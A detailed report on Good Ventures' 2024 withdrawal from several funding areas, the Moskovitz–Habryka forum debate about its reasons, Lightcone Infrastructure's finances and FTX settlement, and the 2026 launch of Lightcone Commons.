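The last two rows are the least certain. Habryka described his account as partly speculative, though a forum participant also listed gene editing, with some doubt about what it covered. Jamie Harris, whose organisation Leaf works with high-school students, attributed its loss of funding to an Open Philanthropy policy against community-building grants for minors. That policy may have been unrelated to the June announcement.

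The distinction between leaving an area and declining to enter it is also not entirely clear. Berger called digital minds a "potential new focus area", but Greig speculatively estimated that Rethink Priorities had lost significant funding for research on digital sentience because of the change.

### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz spent hours on the forum answering questions about the decision. He wrote that money had come to feel almost infinite, and that he and his colleagues had assumed their other resources were infinite too. But every cause took some of his energy, and he was less willing to give it to causes he doubted.

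Moskovitz's example was insect welfare. He had thought about it for a long time and might still be convinced, but he was not yet persuaded that the money should go to insects instead of chickens, cows or pigs. The sums were small, but farm animal welfare included more and more small areas like this one, and he would have preferred to see "someone who actually feels strongly about that take the wheel". He had deferred to others "for a really long time, until it became too much".

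He also felt responsible for what grantees did with the money, and did not want to discover that he had paid for a platform for someone he loathed. At first he had tried to remove only the grants that troubled him, but his impression of a grant when he made it did not reliably predict how he would feel about the results. He added that he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough either, which was a large change for a foundation that had relied on its advice.

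The rationality community worried Moskovitz most in this respect. Many of its members value "decoupling", or judging a claim separately from its social associations and the speaker's other beliefs. He thought this had become a kind of purity test, in which the community welcomed people with fringe opinions as long as at least one of their unpopular views was true. Habryka replied that the community did not dismiss people on one topic because of their views on another, but was very selective about whom it came to respect. Another participant thought LessWrong was no more provocative than the EA Forum.

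Politics added to the strain on Moskovitz, who wrote during the 2024 election campaign that he was anxious about retribution for his and Tuna's national political work. He was willing to accept this because he believed in the work, but it left him less energy to defend grants he was unsure about. His political giving was already part of the public criticism of his grants. In an article about fellows with Open Philanthropy funding who worked on AI in Congress and federal agencies, the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation reported that the couple had donated overwhelmingly to Democrats. The outlet is partisan, but it took the donation record from OpenSecrets, which tracks political money.

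### Whether the reason was reputation

Many readers summed up the reasons for the exits as concern about public relations. Moskovitz called "PR risk" "an unnecessarily narrow mental frame" for the decision. He wrote that it also involved energy, attention, stress and political influence, and that these constrained him more than money did.

One early comment had encouraged the narrower reading. Habryka guessed that "limited capacity" was a euphemism, and that Moskovitz and Tuna did not think the work was valuable. He also guessed that they especially disliked grants that could harm their reputation or were "weird" in a way that caused them other problems. Moskovitz rejected the first guess, saying he generally believed all the areas were valuable in expectation.

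He called the second guess basically right, but thought the harm fell on the whole movement, not just on him and Tuna. He wrote that research on digital minds encouraged people to think that AI safety was about "Terminator scenarios", in which AI becomes dangerous by becoming conscious, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. He then withdrew the statement because he felt readers had misunderstood what he was agreeing with.

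Moskovitz later explained that he had endorsed Habryka's guess because it went beyond reputation. He had not meant to argue against research on digital minds, which he considered to be within the circle of moral concern. He thought a different funder could support the research with less harm to AI safety, ideally one who would also take part in the intellectual and public debate. The withdrawn comment is therefore a poor guide to his view of the research. But even in his later explanation, he assumed that funding both subjects would make one harder to defend.

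The argument resumed with *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast episode in which Timothy Telleen-Lawton and a co-host interviewed Habryka. Habryka said that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. By his account, a project now had to be *obviously* low-risk to get funding, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response.

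In the online discussion of the episode, a listener objected that Moskovitz had repeatedly rejected "reputation" as an oversimplification. The listener thought Moskovitz also felt morally responsible for what he funded and found it draining to answer for grants he had no time to examine. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had complained about specific misreadings but had confirmed the overall account.

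The listener's account fits the evidence better. Reputation was one of Moskovitz's concerns, but it does little to explain why he wondered whether money for insects would do more good if it were spent on chickens.

A statement from Open Philanthropy itself supports Habryka's point about exceptions. Berger had written in June 2024 that staff would apply a higher bar to grants that might use up Good Ventures' limited time. If an unusual grant needs an hour of discussion with Moskovitz whether it is for $50,000 or $5 million, staff who get only a few such hours a year will save them for the larger grants. Small, unusual projects then lose out, including some that Moskovitz would have approved if asked.

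### Subjects or associations

Habryka mainly objected that Good Ventures had described the policy misleadingly. Based on an email he had received and what he had heard from others, he thought Good Ventures was "blacklisting various specific methods, associations or conclusions". One would expect a funder that was only leaving a subject to keep supporting an organisation's work on other subjects. Lightcone worked on AI safety, which remained a priority, yet Open Philanthropy could no longer recommend it to Good Ventures.

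Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us* quotes a fuller version of the rule as Habryka understood it. He understood it to mean that Good Ventures would not fund projects involved in almost any amount of rationality community building, even if it was a fraction of their work and there was a strong case for the rest. Under this rule, an organisation that spends 90 percent of its budget on AI safety and 10 percent on events for rationalists would lose all its support from Good Ventures. If Good Ventures stopped funding only the events, the organisation would risk a tenth of that support.

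Moskovitz largely accepted the description. He wrote that he had needed "broad strokes" because he could not know all the grantees and could not separate himself from responsibility for them. He preferred to forgo potential value, and he no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationality community even if supporting it did more good than harm on average. Habryka thanked him for the clarification and said he would not call the announcement a lie, though he thought it should have been more open about this.

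Habryka was right on this point about the rationality community. Readers of a statement about "sub-causes" would not have guessed that an AI safety organisation could become ineligible because of a small part of its work. There is much less evidence that Good Ventures treated the other items this way. Grantees reported losing money for work on invertebrates and wild animals, as the announcement would lead one to expect.

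### Effects on inquiry

Habryka also feared that the policy would discourage people from following arguments to unpopular conclusions. He thought AI risk was too complicated for a funder to decide in advance which conclusions researchers could reach. The people he knew who studied digital minds did so because of their views about how AI would develop, and he expected their findings to affect technical choices about controlling AI systems. He believed a movement that never asked whether those systems had moral value would have strayed from its purpose.

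Some participants doubted that the excluded subjects would have caused much embarrassment. One pointed out that most of the past year's hostile press had been about AI risk and FTX, while Good Ventures was keeping its AI work. Moskovitz answered that he belonged to "the 'less is less' school of PR". Another participant had found that even highly educated friends thought it strange to spend money on the welfare of future AI systems. This participant could easily imagine an article about rich people in Silicon Valley who put robots ahead of people suffering now.

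An animal advocate argued from history that effective altruists should tolerate strange ideas. Other groups already supported meat alternatives and corporate campaigns for chickens when effective altruists began funding them. The advocate thought the movement's distinctive contributions, such as stunning shrimp before slaughter, had come from its willingness to consider odd ideas. If so, effective altruists who excluded such ideas would mostly fund work that others had already discovered.

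This is a good argument for having some funder that accepts strange proposals, but it doesn't show that Good Ventures has to be that funder. Moskovitz drew the same distinction. He conceded the more immediate harm, telling Habryka that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He had not intended it and said he would try to reduce it. He also said that, as far as he knew, Open Philanthropy had not dismissed anyone over the change, and that many of its staff agreed with Habryka.

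### Whether the excluded work attracted donors

Habryka also argued that the strange subjects had attracted most of the field's other large donors: Jaan Tallinn, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. He credited LessWrong, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and early research on subjects such as wild-animal suffering and uploading minds to computers. If this work declined, he expected the field to attract fewer donors and fewer talented people.

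Moskovitz found it hard to believe that these donors would have stayed away if Open Philanthropy had not supported such projects. In his experience, the movement had become less appealing to other funders as it grew, and he thought a different approach might have built a much larger coalition. He suggested that Habryka treat the episode as evidence about how attractive the ideas were.

Both could be right, because a subject can attract a few committed donors while putting off many cautious ones. Nobody in the discussion had evidence about the donors who stayed away. Habryka's side later gained some support when the Navigation Fund, McCaleb's foundation, agreed to cover much of the animal work that Good Ventures had dropped, at least through 2026.

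### The rejected endowment and the search for other donors

Habryka thought Moskovitz could avoid many of these burdens by giving money to good projects without explaining or defending them. He argued that the public tolerates billionaires who buy yachts, so it could tolerate billionaires who did not justify every grant. Moskovitz did not think a funder could separate himself from his grants in this way.

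One reader proposed a more formal separation, in which Good Ventures would give a large sum to an independent organisation that would choose its own grants. If critics objected to a grant, Good Ventures could answer that it had given up control to spread out decisions.

Moskovitz had once proposed the same thing. His team told him it was naive to expect critics to accept the answer, and he thought they were right. He gave the example of Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. In 2019 Moskovitz and Tuna's philanthropy had made a grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported Boudin. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but many people in the city blamed the couple for supporting him, and a public clarification helped only a little.

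Habryka agreed that an endowment would not protect Good Ventures' reputation, but he thought it was worth having because it would have created a funder that Good Ventures could not later overrule. He had recommended one for years but now considered it too late. Moskovitz said he might return to the idea if it became truly impossible to find enough independent donors.

The objection about critics is strong if the purpose is to protect the donor, but much weaker if it is to protect grantees from the donor's change of mind. An organisation with five years of spending in its own endowment could have carried on after June 2024 even if newspapers still associated it with Moskovitz.

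Both men wanted to solve this with more donors. Moskovitz wrote that his apparent power over the unusual grants came from the lack of other funders, not from formal control of Open Philanthropy. He was willing to leave its board, or to enlarge the board so that his vote counted for less. FTX's arrival had felt to him like the start of a more varied group of donors. After FTX collapsed, he became "quite fixated" on the problem, because "Tomorrow, there will be more of us" no longer seemed true.

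FTX also gave Moskovitz a reason to be cautious about how much other donors could help. A second large foundation had not shielded him from criticism, because outsiders saw him as sharing Bankman-Fried's worldview. Another participant saw a conflict between Moskovitz's two aims, because having many donors gives a movement more sources of money, but nobody can stop the least careful donor from funding something that embarrasses the rest.

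Habryka doubted that Open Philanthropy could advise new donors independently, because its staff would still worry about Moskovitz's preferences. If a donor arrived with more than about $200 million, he thought some of the staff should leave and set up a separate organisation to advise that donor. He also complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged his earlier work on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants, which could have brought in other funders. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear this and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the time the field had lost.

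One writer on LessWrong wanted a new foundation that would deliberately fund what Good Ventures left out, such as macrostrategy, the rationality community and advocacy aimed at Republicans. The writer suggested that a second foundation could specialise in digital minds, invertebrates and wild animals, and that even a donor with $10 million might attract larger donors by showing publicly that the work was fundable.

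### How much freedom Open Philanthropy kept

Before 2024, Good Ventures almost never rejected Open Philanthropy's recommendations. Habryka argued that this was no longer true, and that it made little sense to say that Open Philanthropy "funded" anything. Muehlhauser agreed about the wording and said his team was changing how it spoke.

Habryka and Berger disagreed about how much had changed in practice. Habryka was confident that Open Philanthropy's staff would say they could no longer make a "non-trivial" part of their most valuable grants. Berger accepted "non-trivial" but thought it was a matter of judgement whether the shift was "huge".

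The staff's main alternative was to recommend grants to other donors. Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy regularly advised more than 20 philanthropists besides Good Ventures on catastrophic risks. In the past year it had helped direct tens of millions of dollars from them, some of it to organisations that Good Ventures had just left. The donors declined most recommendations, but together they often funded the projects staff wanted to support. Good Ventures was still one of the most flexible donors his team advised on AI.

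Habryka estimated that Good Ventures still supplied about 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser denied this. Berger later reported that other donors had provided about 15 percent of the funds Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, which would put Good Ventures' share at about 85 percent.

The two percentages measure different things. Habryka discounted money that donors might have given anyway. He took one large pooled fund, apparently the Lead Exposure Action Fund, and spread its money over four years, which came to about $20 million a year from other donors. He credited Open Philanthropy with half of that, or $10 million, which is less than 2 percent of the $600 million from Good Ventures. He knew of no other projects of the same size. Berger's percentage covers funds "raised or directed" without that discount.

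Neither overall percentage is much help to an AI safety group, because the lead fund's money could not go to AI. Muehlhauser said that his own team relied less on Good Ventures than Habryka's estimate implied, and Habryka conceded that he knew less about AI policy. But Habryka had a point that applicants whom Good Ventures had ruled out now depended on a loose set of donors with different interests, and on staff deciding that a proposal was worth showing to those donors.

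### Right-of-centre AI policy

The most heated factual dispute was about politics. Habryka had written that Open Philanthropy did not want to fund anything "even slightly right of center in any policy work", and attributed this to Moskovitz's involvement with the Democratic Party. When Austin Chen of Manifund reposted the comment in reply to Tremlett, Zachary Robinson, by then running the Centre for Effective Altruism, answered "This is false" but gave no evidence. Habryka was annoyed because he had explained his reasoning at length and several people close to Open Philanthropy had told him much the same thing.

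Less than two weeks later, Muehlhauser confirmed that there was a restriction. He said it covered only some kinds of advocacy, had fuzzy boundaries, and was far narrower than Habryka had claimed. David Mathers asked which kinds, but Muehlhauser did not answer in that discussion. So Robinson was right to reject Habryka's sweeping version, but his flat denial could have misled readers into thinking there was no restriction.

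Participants searched the grant record for counterexamples. The grants they found mostly concerned other subjects or other countries, and none went to a right-of-centre American group working on AI.

| Group | Work | Grants on Open Philanthropy's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Fellowships in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, including on AI | Good Ventures was still funding it in November 2024 |
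| Niskanen Center | American immigration policy | Three grants |
| Nolan Center for Justice, American Conservative Union | Criminal justice reform | Support in 2021 |
| Civita | Norwegian development aid | Support for work with conservative lawmakers |

Horizon is the most relevant to AI. Muehlhauser pointed out that its fellows regularly worked with Republicans, and he expected more such work after the party's victories in the 2024 elections. Habryka agreed that Good Ventures would fund bipartisan groups. He thought Horizon was safe partly because it looked professional and said little in public, but predicted that it might lose its support if a former fellow became prominent on the right. Another critic of Open Philanthropy's policy grants suggested checking what share of a "bipartisan" group's staff were Republicans.

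The participant who mentioned Niskanen and the Nolan Center in the discussion of lost funding thought Moskovitz objected to the racist opinions of some people the rationality community attracted, not to conservatives in general. This would fit Moskovitz's comment about paying for someone's platform, but it does not explain why Good Ventures would avoid right-of-centre AI advocacy that had no connection to the rationality community.

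Habryka also had o1-preview, an OpenAI model, search a spreadsheet of 151 grants from 2024 for right-of-centre American political groups, and it found none. Jeff Kaufman asked what a search for left-of-centre work would find. The model listed 11 grants worth $6.4 million, about 4 percent of the money, for causes such as housing reform, global health and plant-based food. Kaufman considered housing reform neither left nor right, and Habryka thought the model's answer was not very good. None of the 11 grants concerned AI, so the exercise is weak evidence about AI policy.

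A larger disagreement was about the effect on the field. Habryka argued that policy groups would avoid the political right for fear of losing Good Ventures' money, which would make AI safety more partisan. Muehlhauser replied that money was not the obstacle, because Open Philanthropy considered work with conservatives "especially urgent and neglected" and other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for it. He said his team had searched for years but found only a few projects that seemed good enough. He added that most people in AI governance were personally left of centre and had more contacts on that side.

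A shortage of good applications fits both explanations. Few capable conservatives may have been interested in AI risk, as Muehlhauser's account suggests. But people who expected a refusal would also have had little reason to start a group or apply. Habryka thought Open Philanthropy had not met many of those who could do the work, partly because of its own earlier choices. He knew of one or two projects, which he did not name, that had found money elsewhere, and he thought Open Philanthropy had been slightly unhelpful to them.

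### Macrostrategy groups

There is even less public evidence about macrostrategy. Habryka listed the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute among groups that could not get Open Philanthropy's support, though it had supported both before. The June announcement cannot have affected the Future of Humanity Institute, which had closed in April 2024.

He named AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers and studies how the technology might develop, as a good group that Open Philanthropy had funded fairly recently. He would not have been surprised to see that support end, because the group also wanted to think about AI sentience. Open Philanthropy's governance team continued to fund strategic analysis and the tracking of AI trends in 2024, so Good Ventures had not ruled out all research on the long-run course of AI.

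Habryka's list of individuals who could no longer get funding needs similar caution. It included Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI and the long-run future, but Carlsmith was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy in 2024, according to Berger's review of the year. Habryka explained that he meant funding for whatever each person considered most important, which is much harder to check. He attributed the Alignment Research Center's absence from the grant list to a conflict of interest between people at the two organisations.

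### The partial reversal of October 2025

On 1 October 2025, about 15 months after the announcement, Berger wrote that Good Ventures was now open to supporting Open Philanthropy's recommendations on digital minds. Open Philanthropy had not yet decided which team would handle the work or whether to invite applications publicly. Good Ventures would also consider a wider range of grants in right-of-centre AI policy and a couple of smaller areas, such as macrostrategy and futurism, but would judge them case by case for now.

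Berger did not explain why Good Ventures had changed its mind, and he named no group that would gain or regain funding. He did not think the change was huge in practice, because Open Philanthropy could increasingly send promising projects to other donors. His phrase "a wider range" implies that Good Ventures had already been willing to consider some right-of-centre AI policy, which supports Muehlhauser's account over Habryka's original claim, but it also confirms that there had been limits.

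The new position meant that a researcher on digital minds no longer faced a clear refusal. It helped a conservative policy group less, because the group still had no published standard for judging its chances and would need staff to use some of Good Ventures' limited attention on its case.

Berger announced no change for invertebrates, wild animals or rationality community building, the subjects Moskovitz had been most explicit about in 2024. More donors might share the work of defending a grant, but they would not remove Moskovitz's doubts about insects or make him willing to answer for the rationality community.

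## Lightcone Infrastructure, which lost both funders

Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where many alignment researchers publish. It also runs Lighthaven, a campus of about 30,000 square feet in downtown Berkeley that other groups rent for conferences and research programmes. In 2022 it had three large funders: the Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and SFF. The Future Fund closed that November, and by late 2024 Good Ventures no longer accepted Open Philanthropy's recommendations to support Lightcone. Lightcone lost a main funder each time, so its accounts show how both shocks affected one organisation.

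Habryka set out the losses in November 2024 in Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, an appeal for donations. He treated the three funders as roughly equal. Two-thirds of the money had gone with FTX and Open Philanthropy. Tallinn was keeping back half of SFF's third to recover an advance, so the share left was

1 − 2/3 − 1/6 = 1/6.

Lightcone Infrastructure's spending fell by less than the funding it lost, because it also had venue income and new donors. During 2023, it cut spending from about $8 million a year to $3 million. The $8 million probably includes part of Lighthaven's renovation, which cost about $6 million and would have ended anyway. The cut came before Good Ventures' June 2024 announcement, so the announcement cannot explain it.

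| Source | Amount | When |
|---|---|---|
| FTX grants | About $4 million, of which Lightcone later returned about half | March to October 2022 |
| Open Philanthropy | $2.96 million over two years | 2023 |
| Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb | $1 million each | 2023 |
| The blogger Scott Alexander | $100,000 | 2023 |
| Habryka himself | About $300,000 | End of 2023 |
| Tallinn and SFF's operating company | $1.7 million for the FTX settlement | 2024 |
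| Public appeal | More than $2.1 million | November 2024 to January 2025 |
| All donations, including part of the appeal | About $3.1 million | 2025 |
| Lighthaven's customers | $1.8 million, then $3.2 million | 2024 and 2025 |

The table omits Open Philanthropy's grant of September 2022 and SFF's regular grants before 2025.

### The FTX lawsuit

According to Habryka, Lightcone had spent almost all its FTX grants by the time FTX failed, mainly on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and an office for researchers. FTX had also paid a $1 million deposit on the hotel that became Lighthaven. The sale closed on 4 November 2022, a week before the bankruptcy, and the escrow company holding the deposit could not find anyone at FTX to take it back.

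FTX's estate wrote to Lightcone in 2023. Habryka spent months choosing a lawyer and left some of the letters unanswered in the meantime, because the lawyers he interviewed told him to wait. He later thought this advice was "kind of a mistake". Lightcone eventually offered about $700,000 of its roughly $900,000 in assets and cash, which was about 17.5 percent of the grants. The estate rejected the offer without a counter-offer.

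On 13 May 2024 the estate sued to recover the money as a fraudulent transfer. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) lists four defendants: the FTX Foundation, two Lightcone companies, and the Center for Applied Rationality, the nonprofit that Lightcone legally belonged to. According to Habryka, one of the Lightcone companies had never done anything and had $50 in the bank.

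Accounts of the sum differ. Protos's *FTX chasing $5M spent on 'right-wing' conference venue* (2024) describes $4.9 million in transfers and another $1 million for the deposit, which would make $5.9 million. Habryka counted about $4 million in grants and $1 million for the deposit. His total matches the $5 million in Protos's headline, so the $4.9 million probably includes the deposit. He also denied that any FTX money went into buying Lighthaven.

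By November 2024 the case was over. Lightcone had returned about half of what it received from FTX and spent about another 15 percent on legal fees. On $4 million of grants, that would be about $2 million for the estate, nearly three times Lightcone's first offer, and $600,000 for lawyers. Effective Ventures, by comparison, repaid the estate everything it had received in 2022.

One forum reader asked why Lightcone had not volunteered to return the money, as the Alignment Research Center did. Habryka replied that he probably would have if Lightcone had still had it. Lightcone ran out of money in early 2023 and stayed in the red until about the third quarter. That year Habryka asked both Open Philanthropy and SFF for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and SFF gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing liabilities.

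Tallinn and SFF's operating company later supplied $1.7 million towards the settlement, $1.29 million of it as an advance on future donations. When SFF's evaluators recommend a grant to Lightcone, Tallinn pays only half until the withheld halves add up to $1.29 million, so the evaluators have to recommend $2.58 million before he pays in full again. SFF was already hard for Lightcone to rely on, since about half of its evaluators usually had to recuse themselves from decisions about Lightcone, often because they were friends of the staff.

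The suit also delayed Habryka's plan to build a successor to the Future of Humanity Institute, where researchers could do open-ended thinking about humanity's future. Lightcone was poorly suited to host a new institute while it was a defendant in a bankruptcy case.

### When Open Philanthropy stopped

Open Philanthropy began withdrawing from Lightcone before Good Ventures announced its exits. In 2023 it recommended two grants to Lightcone totalling $2.96 million over two years. Of this, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and $370,000 was an exit grant for the rest of Lightcone's work.

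The grant record doesn't include a reason for the exit. Open Philanthropy had raised its funding bar that January, and the work may have fallen below it. Moskovitz's worries about reputation may also have contributed, since Habryka said they grew sometime between mid-2023 and early 2024. Either way, this loss was not part of the June 2024 decision.

Good Ventures' 2024 decision ended the chance of renewing the larger grant, worth about $1.3 million a year. Eli Rose, who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, replied to the appeal that Good Ventures had exited before Open Philanthropy decided whether to continue funding Lightcone and at what level. He was not sure what it would have decided. Renewal at the same rate would have covered about two-thirds of the $1.9 million gap that Lightcone expected in a normal year. If Open Philanthropy would have stopped anyway,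 the decision's only effect on Lightcone that year was to remove the chance to apply again.

### Venue income and smaller donors

Lightcone bought the hotel for $16.5 million when money for AI safety was easy to find. FTX gave nothing directly for Lighthaven but encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively. Habryka originally expected Lighthaven to need about $1 million a year in donations to stay open. After the funders left, it had to come much closer to covering its own costs. The costs below include $1 million a year in interest on a mortgage from Tallinn.

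| Lighthaven | Costs | Revenue | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, forecast | $1.8 million | $1.0 million | $0.8 million |
| 2024, actual | $2.6 million | $1.8 million | $0.8 million |
| 2025, forecast | $2.6 million | $2.6 million | None |
| 2025, actual | $3.6 million | $3.2 million | $0.4 million |

Revenue and costs exceeded the forecast in both years. The extra $800,000 that customers paid in 2024 therefore did not reduce the need for donations, but the gap between costs and revenue halved in 2025.

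Lightcone had set its prices generously. It asked many of its regular customers for the most they would pay, estimated the extra cost of hosting them, and charged the midpoint. A customer willing to pay $60,000 for an event that cost Lightcone $30,000 would pay $45,000. When a reader suggested charging close to the maximum, Habryka said Lightcone had already moved towards ordinary negotiation, but people resist giving up most of the benefit from a deal.

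Donations came from more people than before. In June 2023 Lightcone Infrastructure asked for $3 million to $6 million, saying funding had been tight since FTX collapsed. Buterin and McCaleb each gave $1 million that year, before Good Ventures announced its 2024 exits, so their gifts helped replace FTX's money rather than Good Ventures'.

In 2024 Lightcone cut salaries by an average of half for six to eight months, and Habryka took no pay. Lightcone normally aimed to pay about 70 percent of what staff could earn in similar industry jobs, so the cut brought average pay down to about a third of industry levels. Habryka expected to lose staff if the cuts continued.

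Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank when it began its November 2024 appeal. It needed about $1.9 million to cover its usual gap and another $1 million for an interest payment it had postponed from November to March. Habryka estimated that even laying off all the specialised software engineers and a third of the core staff would cut spending by at most about 20 percent, because two mortgage payments made up $2 million of the roughly $3 million needed.

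The appeal offered benches with plaques and named gardens for larger gifts. It had raised over $2.1 million when it ended in January 2025. This was short of the $3 million goal but just above $2 million, below which Lightcone would probably have shut down or made very deep cuts. One person who gave $5,000 was disappointed by Good Ventures' exits and keen to help fill the gap. Most donors who explained their gifts in the comments wrote about what they had gained from LessWrong or Lighthaven.

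SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, another of the Centre for Effective Altruism's funds, gave more in mid-2025, which let Lightcone make the postponed interest payment without borrowing. Over the year, donors covered $400,000 for Lighthaven, about $1.7 million for LessWrong and other projects, and the $1 million in postponed interest.

On 13 December 2025 Lightcone appealed for donations again, in Habryka's *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone* (2025). It needed about $2 million for 2026, hoped for $3 million, and expected to shut down and start selling Lighthaven if it could not raise $1.4 million. SFF agreed to add 25 cents for every dollar donated, on up to $2.6 million of donations, but Tallinn's advance reduced this to 12.5 cents.

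Lightcone's donation page (Lightcone Infrastructure, 2025) later showed $1,457,155 raised towards a $2 million goal, $57,000 above the level at which Lightcone planned to close. If the match applied to the whole amount, it would add about $182,000, and Lightcone would still be about $360,000 short. The page may understate the total, because Lightcone encourages large donors to send money directly.

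Lightcone also took on different work. It built the website for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how advanced AI might develop, which got more than 9 million views. It helped promote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In one week it built a site for *Deciding to Win*, a report on reforming the Democratic Party. The report's team asked Lightcone to publish a disclaimer that hiring Lightcone did not mean endorsing its other activities or philosophical views.

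Some of the new work paid for itself, or nearly did. LessOnline, an annual conference for bloggers, made $50,000 to $100,000 in 2025 after barely breaking even the year before. Inkhaven, where 41 writers paid to spend a month at Lighthaven and publish every day, nearly covered its costs. But Lightcone did less to improve the software that other funders use to divide their grants, largely because it lacked the money.

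### Whether cost-effectiveness played a part

Habryka argued in the 2024 appeal that Lightcone's funders could no longer support it for reasons "mostly orthogonal to cost-effectiveness". A year later he blamed "political or institutional constraints". His explanation is plainly true of FTX's bankruptcy and of the half that Tallinn withheld, but less clearly true of Open Philanthropy.

His best evidence comes from Open Philanthropy's surveys, which asked people doing promising work on catastrophic risks what had helped them get into that work. In 2020 Open Philanthropy weighted the answers by how valuable it expected each person's work to be, then divided each organisation's budget by its score. The cost per point was $46 for LessWrong, $88 for 80,000 Hours, and $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum. In the 2023 survey, about 40 people listed LessWrong among their most important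 influences and about 15 listed Lightcone's other work, compared with 125 for 80,000 Hours. Habryka calculated that Lightcone received 6.8 mentions per million dollars and 80,000 Hours received 6.4, but he left out the cost of building Lighthaven and called the calculation "an abuse of numbers".

Rose thought the method broadly made sense and that LessWrong had been strongly positive for AI safety. But he pointed out that the surveys were poor at detecting harm and reached people who had benefited. They also measured the average effect of past money, and the next dollar could do much less, because LessWrong's users write most of its content. He guessed that returns fell 3 to 10 times more steeply than for many other grantees, which he called "a very made-up number". He had no strong view on Lightcone's other current projects.

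So Open Philanthropy's staff valued LessWrong, as Habryka said. The surveys are little help in judging Lighthaven, which had barely opened when the second one ended. By then, Open Philanthropy had given an exit grant for all of Lightcone's work except LessWrong and new projects.

Some readers of the appeal questioned its value for money. One divided $2 million by half of the roughly 4,000 monthly users on Lightcone's charts and calculated that LessWrong cost about $1,000 a year per active user. Habryka replied that the charts averaged weekly figures. About 10,000 people logged in each month, which would lower the reader's result to $400. About 230,000 people visited each month, at a cost of roughly $9 each. The reader gave $200 anyway and thought LessWrong was very plausibly the best web forum. Another donor, who gave $3,000, thought that money beyond the $3 million needed to avoid large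 cuts would probably do more good elsewhere.

A harsher critic, Czynski, argued that LessWrong encouraged groupthink and had drawn discussion away from independent blogs, so its growth could be harmful. Another reader tested the second claim by counting comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog. It had 284 comments on 21 posts in early 2017, before the new LessWrong opened, and 259 on 17 posts in a 2020 series, which received another 349 on LessWrong. This is evidence against the claim, but it covers only one popular blogger, and Czynski also complained about the quality of discussion.

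In June 2024 Protos repeated a report in *The Guardian* that supporters of eugenics and scientific racism had spoken at conferences at Lighthaven. Outside groups organise most of the venue's events, but Moskovitz did not want to answer for associations of this kind.

Habryka counts such concerns as separate from cost-effectiveness, but a grant does less good if an association makes politicians or scientists less willing to take AI risk seriously. One reader who gave $10,000 worried about this, and thought the most important question might be whether governments heard about AI risk from esteemed professors or from "nerdy weirdos like many of us here". If so, the reader thought, it might have been better if LessWrong had never existed. Habryka wrote that the harm done by Lightcone's wider community was probably comparable to the good, and that he did not know which was larger, but he argued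 that Lightcone had reduced the harm. A funder could accept his estimate of the community and still reasonably doubt that supporting its institutions was worth the risk.

Moskovitz's own statements still support Habryka on the main point, because they indicate that Moskovitz wanted to stop being responsible for the rationality community even if supporting it did more good than harm. Habryka's explanation is therefore probably right for LessWrong, but ordinary doubts about value for money remain a plausible explanation for Lighthaven and the 2023 exit.

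### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026 Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, a joint funding platform based on the S-process, which Lightcone had helped develop for SFF. Each donor writes a funding order, listing which project should get money first, how much it should get before the next project becomes a better use of money, and so on until the budget runs out. Evaluators write funding orders too, and donors can list an evaluator in their order just as they would a project. The evaluator then decides how to allocate that part of the donor's money.

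As in the S-process, donors share a project's cost in proportion to their budgets, but only up to the amount each wants to give it. Suppose one donor has $10 million and would fund a project up to $100,000, while another has $5 million and would fund it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, so the first donor pays about $66,700 and the second about $33,300. The second donor then pays the remaining $50,000 alone, for a total of about $83,300.

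No donor can block another's grant. Until a round ends, donors can change their budgets or leave. At the end, everyone approves the final list and promises to pay within two months. Lightcone bars anyone who fails to pay from future rounds and tries to find a replacement. For urgent projects, donors can give chosen people a budget for immediate grants. If one of these people gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round awards to the project refills that person's budget.

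Mowshowitz (thezvi) called the platform a strong version of an urgently needed idea in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* and expected it to complement SFF. He is also one of the platform's evaluators, who normally receive 2 percent of the money they direct. Lightcone charges donors another 3 percent.

Donors have full control over their money, but Habryka has a good deal of influence over the advice they get. He runs the platform, is an evaluator, and selects the other evaluators, except any that donors bring. Lightcone's staff also rate every application from one to five stars before the evaluators read it. One reader asked whether this would steer money towards the staff's preferences.

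The first round was much larger than planned. Habryka's initial list of donors added up to about $24 million. This included $10 million from Tallinn, if others gave as much, and about $5 million from Moskovitz, who would give $10 million over the first year if the round went well. By 1 November 2026, Lightcone Commons expected to direct about $45 million, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. The platform had not published the results or said who supplied the extra money, though Manifold Markets had announced a grant of $275,000. It had fifteen evaluators and hoped to hold a round every month.

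Moskovitz was using a service run by an organisation that Good Ventures had refused to fund. He also supplied $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round. This does not mean that he had changed his mind about the rationality community, because he can choose what his money supports on Lightcone Commons. Lightcone receives a fee from him, which at the standard rate would be $150,000 on $5 million of grants.

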